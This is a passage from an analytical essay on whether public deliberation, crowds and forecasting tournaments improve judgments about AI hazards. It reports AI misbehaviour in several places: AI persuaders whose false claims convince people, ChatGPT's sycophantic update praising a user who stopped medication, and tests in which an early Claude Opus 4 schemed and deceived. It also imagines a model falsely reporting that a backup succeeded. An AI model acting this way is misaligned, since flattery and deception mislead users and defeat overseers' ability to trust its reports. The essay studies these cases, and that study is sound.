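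| November 2025, glasses | 319 in the US | What should AI glasses record, and who should decide? | Support for letting users control recording rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent |
| November 2025, agents | 503 in India and the US | How should people use agents? | Participants favoured low-risk tasks, and were open to riskier ones with safeguards such as user approval |

The samples resembled each country's population in age and gender, but they consisted of people willing to take part. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, about a third of whom expressed interest. Only 39 per cent of the people the organisers then invited took part. A control group of 1,108 people completed the surveys without attending, which helps separate the forum's effects from those of outside events.

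Participants did learn some facts. Chang and colleagues asked five multiple-choice questions that people could answer from the briefing materials, and scores rose on all five in every country except Brazil, where one fell slightly. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 34 to 50 per cent, and the share of Germans from 40 to 60 per cent.

Participants learned much less about how the technology works. At the 2025 forum on glasses, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent. But afterwards only 13 per cent knew what kind of data language models use, almost the same share as before, and fewer than half knew how models learn. People who don't know these basics would struggle to judge whether a safety test is convincing.

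Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, writes that deliberation certainly makes people better informed and better equipped to weigh trade-offs. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab and has organised hundreds of deliberative polls. The knowledge scores modestly support the claim that people become better informed, but they don't test whether people get better at weighing trade-offs. Participants' favourable reviews don't test this either, because people can enjoy a discussion that misleads them. In the forum on glasses, for example, 87 per cent found the event valuable.

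Some of the opinion questions also concerned facts. After the 2023 forum, participants in all four countries were more likely to agree, correctly, that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. They were less likely to agree that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. Nobody could check that prediction at the time, so the change might have been an improvement or a new mistake.

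National citizens' panels on AI have been smaller. Eleven members of the public followed events around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and then made recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. Like the Stanford forums, these panels mainly discussed what people wanted from AI and from those who govern it.

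No organiser of these forums or panels appears to have tested whether discussion made people's judgments about AI risk more accurate. They didn't need to if their aim was to learn what informed people want. But without such a test, the forums don't show that the public can estimate danger. Organisers could run one by asking participants, before and after the discussion, to forecast outcomes that will be known within a year, such as the number of hospitals disrupted by AI-assisted attacks. They could then compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of a control group's.

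### How organisers and AI systems can steer a discussion

Whoever writes the briefing and chooses the speakers can influence the result without lying. For example, a briefing on the release of a model might accurately describe ten benefits but only two dangers. Participants would then share an error that they could not easily correct through discussion.

In all ten national samples from the forums held between 2023 and 2025, people viewed AI's impact more favourably after deliberating, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have corrected unfounded fears, or they may have responded to the framing of events organised with a company that sells AI. The available results don't show which. At the forum on glasses, 20 per cent of participants agreed that the discussion software had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

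As a precaution, the organisers of the 2025 forum on agents had reviewers from universities and non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology check the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. A stronger test would be to give some groups a briefing written by critics and others a briefing written by developers. If each group's conclusions followed its briefing, the organisers would know that the choice of material determined the outcome.

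AI systems that summarise people's views can introduce bias. Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation run through companies' chatbots, but she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to assist deliberation, but acknowledges that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't yet establish that such tools work reliably elsewhere.

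A more direct danger is that participants will consult a chatbot that sets out to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

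The effect extended to charitable giving. In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

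False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. This is strong evidence against Landemore's reliance on listeners to filter out bad contributions, at least when they face a fluent AI alone. In a deliberating group, other members can object, but they may not be able to check dozens of claims before the discussion moves on.

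The danger is greatest when the persuader has a stake in the decision. A developer that wants to release a model may also control one of the most persuasive systems, and could decide which positions it can be used to argue for. Organisers could require both sides to use the same model, as in the debate experiments, and limit how much each side writes. They could also have independent checkers correct false claims before participants vote.

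The timing of the vote also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assembly that votes at the end of a weekend would measure such an effect near its peak. If a decision can wait, a second vote some months later would show how much of the change lasted.

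## How outsiders find hazards that specialists miss

One person is enough to add a hazard to a list, whereas in a vote the majority can overrule the one person who knows better. Widening the group therefore helps if it raises the chance that someone will notice a hazard.

### How the chance of finding a hazard grows

Suppose that each of n people has a probability q of noticing a particular hazard, and that they notice or miss it independently. Each person misses it with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that at least one person notices it is

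1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a hazard, ten people have an 18 per cent chance of finding it, 100 have an 87 per cent chance, and 200 have a 98 per cent chance. If the same 200 people voted on which hazards to list, and each voted only for hazards they had noticed themselves, this hazard would almost never get a majority.

Who takes part can matter more than how many do. In the release example, suppose that some hospital scanners run old software that nobody can update, so any flaw the AI model finds in it will stay open for years. An AI specialist might have a 1 per cent chance of thinking of this, and a hospital technician a 30 per cent chance. Five technicians would then have an 83 per cent chance of raising it. A group of 100 AI specialists would have a 63 per cent chance, and would need 178 members to match the technicians.

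A group is more likely to find a hazard when its members' chances of noticing it are uneven, even if the average chance stays the same. Ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hazard will find it 65 per cent of the time. If two of them have a 50 per cent chance and the other eight have none, the average is still 10 per cent, but the group finds the hazard 75 per cent of the time. The group's chance of missing the hazard is the product of its members' chances of missing it, and for any given average that product is largest when the chances are equal.

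The formula fails when members of a group share blind spots. Suppose each member notices 2 per cent of a large set of hazards, but they have all learned from the same incident reports. If 40 per cent of the hazards are of a kind those reports never mention, nobody in the group can think of them, and each member must notice 3.3 per cent of the rest to notice 2 per cent overall.

| People | Hazards found if members notice independently | Hazards found with the shared blind spot |
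|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The blind spot hardly matters in a small group, which misses most hazards anyway. In a large group, it limits the share of hazards found to 60 per cent, and adding similar people cannot raise that limit. Adding a second group with an equally large but unrelated blind spot would raise it to 84 per cent, because only 16 per cent of the hazards would fall in both blind spots.

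A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people submit three concerns each, and 30 of the 3,000 describe real hazards that the specialists had missed. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 500 hours. A reviewer who recognises 90 per cent of the real hazards and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the other concerns will pass on 27 real hazards and about 149 false ones. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to tell them apart, and one who shares the specialists' blind spot may reject the reports that would have corrected it.

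### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Experts discarded good warnings after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. In May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where farmers live by selling lambs. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with these farmers. Government scientists at first said the fallout would have no effect. In June the government banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the area, and the scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. Years later, about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions.

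The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile. Grass roots took it up again, the sheep ate the grass, and the contamination kept returning. The farmers didn't discover this mistake. According to Wynne, some ecologists said afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advisory system ignored them. If so, a wider range of experts would have been enough to catch the most damaging error.

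The farmers caught errors that scientists and officials made about sheep. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots of hillside to test whether it reduced contamination in the sheep kept there. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. Every local farmer knew that valley grass was so scarce that the flocks would strip it within days.

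The two sides also disagreed about where the caesium had come from. The contaminated area lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear site that had a serious reactor fire in 1957, and many farmers suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. The scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 radiation to caesium-134 radiation, which rises over time because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. For more than a year the scientists presented this evidence as proof that Chernobyl was to blame. They later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

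This only partly vindicates the farmers. They were right to doubt the official certainty and to ask for measurements of the hilltops from before 1986. The ministry instead sent them later data, and then data for the coastal lowlands. But some of the farmers' own theories were weak. Some thought that officials had known about the contamination for years and had been waiting for an accident to blame, which is hard to reconcile with the equally common complaint that the scientists were ignorant. Their experience with sheep also gave them no way to measure isotope ratios.

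The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later re-examined the case while arguing that expertise should be separated from political rights. On their account, the farmers knew things the scientists needed because they were experts on hill sheep, even without formal credentials, and not because they were members of the public. A random sample of British citizens could not have advised the scientists about fences. The case therefore supports finding people with relevant experience, which is a narrower aim than wide participation.

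### Reactor cooling: a hazard that insiders found

Outsiders sometimes help by keeping a hazard from being ignored after insiders have found it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, the cooling water escapes and the core can melt, so each plant has an emergency system to flood the core. An official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, describes tests at an AEC site in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers heated a model core electrically, let its water escape and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

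The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result wasn't conclusive. But nobody had expected it, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents. The AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules that it hoped would settle the matter quietly.

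When news of the tests got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the rules as "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts. The AEC then held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the case for the Union, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups. The citizens' groups brought the challenge, and the Union's scientists did the technical work for them.

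Ford and Kendall call the hearing a watershed, but they were parties to it, and the rules changed only modestly. Three of the four interim criteria survived with altered wording, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). A staff statement in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files shows one substantive change. The staff proposed lowering the maximum temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, because experiments in the hearing record showed how the metal becomes brittle. They also added a limit on how far the tubes may oxidise.

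Ordinary citizens could not have discovered this hazard by themselves, because finding it took a test reactor programme. They and their scientists added persistence, because they had an interest in keeping open a question that the AEC had an interest in closing early.

### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had discussed the dangers the year before at a conference at Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funded much of the work, was about to issue guidelines, but some Harvard biologists still objected to the laboratory. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, the city council held hearings and suspended the research for three months, then extended the suspension for another three.

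The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager chose residents to serve on it. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse and social worker, a hospital board's secretary and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience of biological research. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager explained that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because they were the ones in dispute, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find any without preconceived views.

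According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised its work. But The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the board had taken the extra rules from other groups' studies of the research. The board had mainly shown that laypeople could understand a technical dispute and choose sensibly among precautions others had proposed.

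Some of those precautions reflected the position of people who work in laboratories but don't run them. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring specific safety training for workers and requiring that laboratory technicians sit on the committees overseeing the research.

Residents' more distinctive contribution concerned drains. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that Asilomar's scientists treated safety as a matter of what happened inside the laboratory, while people in Cambridge asked how a laboratory was connected to the streets around it. At the first hearings the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, raised the problem of the sewers, which overflowed into the river. When the company Biogen applied to open a laboratory in the city in 1980, the reconvened board found that many nearby buildings relied on wooden sewer pipes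 more than 100 years old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would be connected to them. Biogen affirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it.

In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism wasn't dangerous, and no harm seems to have followed. The residents were right that bacteria could escape down the drain, but this doesn't show that they had judged the danger correctly. One residents' committee had claimed that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion. The precautions also hindered research. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, and Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city prohibited experiments that the federal guidelines allowed.

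Scientists and residents also overlooked the same hazard. The geneticist George Church, who took part in the research from the beginning, told *The Harvard Crimson* that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons off their agenda. Opening the debate to a whole city didn't help with this hazard because the debate's framing excluded it for everyone.

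### What reviews of many cases found

Three famous cases can't show how often outsiders help. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) covers 239 published studies of public participation in American environmental decisions. Beierle and his colleagues selected these from more than 1,800 and scored each on measures such as whether the participants had added information or improved on the likely alternative. Of the 172 cases with enough evidence for an overall score, 117 scored high, 31 medium and 24 low.

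| Contribution | Cases where participants made it | Cases where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| New information | 49 | 9 |
| Technical analysis | 44 | 26 |
| Innovative ideas | 29 | 6 |
| A broader view of the problem | 25 | 4 |

The first row is the closest to hazard identification. In one case, a citizens' committee pushed successfully for better measurements of pollution in the Buffalo River in New York State. But 181 of the 239 studies had no score for whether participants added information. The 49 successes are 84 per cent of the scored studies but only 21 per cent of all the studies. Authors are probably more likely to mention a contribution than its absence, so the true rate likely lies between these figures.

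Beierle's scoring also leaned towards favourable results. He assumed that some information from the public was better than none, and he often relied on the opinions of participants or of the studies' authors. He considered whether researchers mainly publish successes and concluded that any such bias had little effect on his main findings. He had no comparable decisions made without participation, so he could not measure how much participation had improved the decisions he studied.

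Like the farmers, many of the participants were experts whom the agency didn't employ. Beierle could judge participants' technical skill in 112 cases. Most participants had significant technical ability in about 40 per cent of these cases, and some did in about another 45 per cent. Only in the remaining 15 per cent could the participants be described as the "lay public".

In 2008 the National Research Council reached a favourable conclusion about public participation, but only when it is run well. It recommended that agencies state their assumptions and uncertainties openly, submit official analysis to independent review, return to earlier conclusions when new information arrives, and let participants help formulate the problem. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Research Council* (2008), quoted the Council's warning that participation done poorly "has done more harm than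 good". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, highlighted another passage, in which the Council calls the power to define the questions critical. This power is particularly important in identifying hazards, because an agency that asks only about accidental release is unlikely to hear about terrorism.

### What users have found in deployed AI systems

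People who use AI systems have found faults that developers' tests missed. In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that its software for cropping photographs seemed to favour white faces over black ones, and posted pictures containing both to demonstrate it. Twitter had tested the software for racial bias before release and had found none. It tested again, and in 2021 reported a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8 per cent departure in favour of women. It then largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

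Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces, but Twitter found no evidence of this. The software cropped about three in every hundred pictures away from the head, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. The public had identified one real hazard and raised one false alarm, and it took specialists with access to the software to tell them apart.

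The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found a related fault as a graduate student at MIT, when face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by sex. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini knew where to look from her experience as a black woman, and she had the training to measure what she found. If one group had had the experience and another the training, they would have had to find each other first.

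Developers can lose such information when they combine people's ratings. Companies pay people to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and often keep only the majority's verdict. If 15 of 123 raters call an answer unsafe, the majority verdict is "safe", even if those 15 recognised an insult that the others had never come across. Google researchers addressed this problem in 2023 with DICES, a dataset that preserves the separate ratings 123 Americans gave to each of 350 chatbot conversations.

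A minority's rating doesn't always reveal a hazard, however. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-black language toxic, and more likely to call African American English toxic. Adding such people to a panel makes it more diverse, but mainly adds error. Someone has to ask the dissenters for their reasons, because it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether they reflect experience or prejudice.

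### What the public adds to expert lists of harms

Researchers can also ask people to imagine harms before they occur. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Americans, recruited to include equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants read about a system like current chatbots and a more capable one that might exist in five to ten years. They listed tasks for each and chose the one they thought AI would change most. They then described what could go wrong if the system failed or someone misused it, who would suffer, and what harm would come from never developing it.

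The researchers concluded that these answers complemented experts' lists. For example, participants raised distrust of institutions and the need for regulation to protect mental health. Their judgments about whether to develop an application depended more on the effects of not building it than on the effects of building it. Mun and colleagues note that technology assessments often leave out that comparison. A list of an AI system's dangers would not include, for example, patients who go undiagnosed because the system was never built.

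This is evidence that laypeople name different harms than specialists do, but not that each layperson notices more. Nearly 300 people should name some harms that a few authors left out, even if each person is much less perceptive than each author. A fairer test would give 295 specialists the same questions and 25 minutes to answer them, then count the serious harms that only one group named.

Sorting the answers into categories may also have hidden unusual ones, which may be the most valuable for identifying hazards. Three researchers read 80 participants' responses and drew up categories from them. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then assigned the other responses to those categories. In a test, its assignments showed moderate or substantial agreement with the researchers'. This is a sensible way to find common themes, but a harm that only one person named had a 73 per cent chance of being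 among the responses that GPT-4 sorted, using categories that the researchers had drawn up without seeing it.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns that claims about representation in AI surveys can create an illusion of rigour. Representation matters less for finding hazards than for measuring opinion, because a hazard is no less real if an unrepresentative person finds it. It is more important to know who was missing. A survey on an online research platform, for example, is unlikely to reach people who have lost benefits because they couldn't use a website.

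In a 2023 exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans compared statements about making AI safe and could add their own. One of their leading concerns was that society would rely too much on a technology it didn't understand. Developers can use the resulting ranking to see what people want them to work on first. But ranking by popularity is a poor way to discover hazards, because those that only a few people know about end up at the bottom.

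Much larger consultations are now possible. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. If one person in 10,000 had noticed a particular hazard, a group that size would almost certainly include someone who had. But the interviews asked, among other things, how people used AI and what they hoped for from it. Finding the hazard would require asking users what had gone wrong, then picking out the eight or so relevant answers from 81,000.

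### Whether a public constitution improved a model

The 2023 experiment that Landemore cites in favour of public input is called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In the experiment, members of the public proposed principles and voted on one another's. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the most widely supported ones in the form the training method required. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped in content with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

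The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them equally helpful and harmless.

These results are evidence against the fear that amateurs would make the product worse. But it isn't clear that the public's knowledge caused the improvement. A constitution with more principles about impartiality might reduce bias no matter who wrote it, and Anthropic's staff could have added such principles. The researchers' editing may also have helped.

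A better test would give Anthropic's staff the same amount of time to write a second draft, tell them that bias would be one of the measures, and compare their draft with the public's constitution. Researchers could also remove the public's new principles one at a time, retraining the model each time, to see which ones mattered. If the improvement depended on a principle the staff had never considered, that would be good evidence that the public had noticed something the staff had missed.

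Even then, the result would concern a fault that many people have experienced and an existing test could measure. Landemore adds that Anthropic wrote its new constitution of January 2026 with a small internal team, a few outside experts and input from the model, but did not consult the public.

### When users approved of a fault

OpenAI's ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 shows how public feedback can also conceal a hazard. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely reported exchange, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation in early May.

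According to that explanation, the update had passed its tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

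Users had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that this had weakened other signals that limited flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. More ratings could not have corrected the error, since most people's ratings leaned the same way. Users were rating whether they liked an answer, and people who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to report it as a defect.

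Members of the public nevertheless exposed the problem after the release. Within days, people were posting examples and testing the model with absurd ideas to see whether it would praise them. They succeeded because they described what was wrong instead of pressing a feedback button, and because a few striking examples were enough to reveal the problem. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and some had received bad advice before anyone raised the alarm. A few testers who could delay a release and had to explain their unease in words might have exposed the problem earlier.

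### Which hazards everyday experience can reveal

Ordinary users are best at finding hazards that occur in normal use and that the affected person can recognise. A nurse can see that colleagues approve an AI system's suggestions without reading them, and a parent can see that a child has stopped talking to friends. Because such effects depend on how people behave around the system, developers may have no test for them.

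Some common harms are invisible to the individuals who suffer them. Suppose recruitment software rejects 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 20 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. A rejected applicant can't tell whether their own rejection was unfair. Investigators would need the outcomes of about 290 applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference statistically. In such cases, participation helps only if someone collects and compares people's records.

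Everyday experience can't reveal a hazard in a model that the public has never used. In the detection formula, 1 − (1 − q)^n, q is then zero, so the result is zero however many people take part. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Apollo was outside the company, but it had access to the unreleased model and ran experiments designed to provoke deception. Even after release, a user who notices that a model has made a false statement usually can't tell whether it was deceptive or mistaken.

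Outsiders can help specialists decide what to test. Someone who designs an experiment on deception has to choose a setting where a model has an incentive to make a false report and the falsehood would be hard to detect. A hospital technician may know that the night shift accepts an automated message saying that a backup has succeeded, and that nobody checks the backup until it is needed. She can't test whether an unreleased model would send that message falsely, but she can suggest the test to people who have access to the model.

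## Who has forecast AI best so far

Forecasting tournaments are the closest thing to a direct test of the epistemic argument. Experts, practised generalists and members of the public answer the same questions about the future. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers can check which group was most accurate and whether combining the groups' forecasts would have helped.

### How forecasts are scored

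*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes the usual measure, the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − o)².

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 on every question.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who answers f can expect a score of

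p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when f equals p. If a hospital attack has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the expected score is 0.16 for a forecast of 20 per cent, 0.20 for a forecast of zero, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

Forecasts of rare dangers are harder to score fairly. Suppose a tournament asks about ten unrelated disasters, each with a 3 per cent chance of happening. There is a 74 per cent chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who called all ten impossible will score better than one who correctly gave each a 3 per cent chance.

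### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

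Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
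| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving the two groups' forecasts equal weight would have produced an average probability of about 17 per cent for these outcomes, which is worse than the experts' forecast alone.

The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study. The climate forecasts suggest the second explanation. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

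A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. This is a serious problem for the claim that the public could improve such forecasts, although the result compares individuals and the epistemic argument is about groups.

The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual participant's. If taking a median improved the public's accuracy by as much, the public's median forecast would still be less accurate than a typical participant's.

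Individual participants were also less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Their median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change therefore works well in most forecasting, but it led to poor forecasts about AI.

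### The record since then

Superforecasters were too cautious about AI in other tests as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, which anyone can join. This supports open participation, but the people who choose to forecast on Metaculus are unusually interested in the subject.

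In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and has served on a forecasting panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

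| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
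| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last row shows that a large group of specialists can be badly wrong. More than a thousand published researchers answered in December 2024, and their median forecast was wrong by almost three decades. Todd was also wrong, giving AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

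Company leaders' relative success in forecasting AI is some evidence against the argument for wider participation, because they are a tiny group. But they also profit when investors expect rapid progress, so many of them might have made the same predictions even if progress had been slow. This makes their success weaker evidence of good judgment.

These results also provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all tend to be too low. Four outcomes with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of them were informal.

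Superforecasters have since changed their views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what experts, superforecasters and members of the public told the institute in spring 2026 about the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

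| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| When that horizon will reach 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The figures are medians. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. That result exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

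On this question, the public's median forecast was almost as accurate as the experts', even though the public expected much slower progress over the longer term. Superforecasters, who had been the most cautious group in 2022, now expected the fastest progress. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, while the public had barely changed its estimate. If willingness to revise a forecast matters as much as the first forecast, a one-off public consultation is a poor substitute for a panel that meets repeatedly.

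All three groups may still expect AI to progress too slowly. Asked when AI would outperform most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century.

Insiders expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

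Nobody can score these answers yet. The recent record favours the staff, who may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. But they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress. The question about work compares different jobs, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

### How little debate changed people's minds

The 2022 tournament also tested whether discussion would bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. Superforecasters and experts then joined the same groups, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

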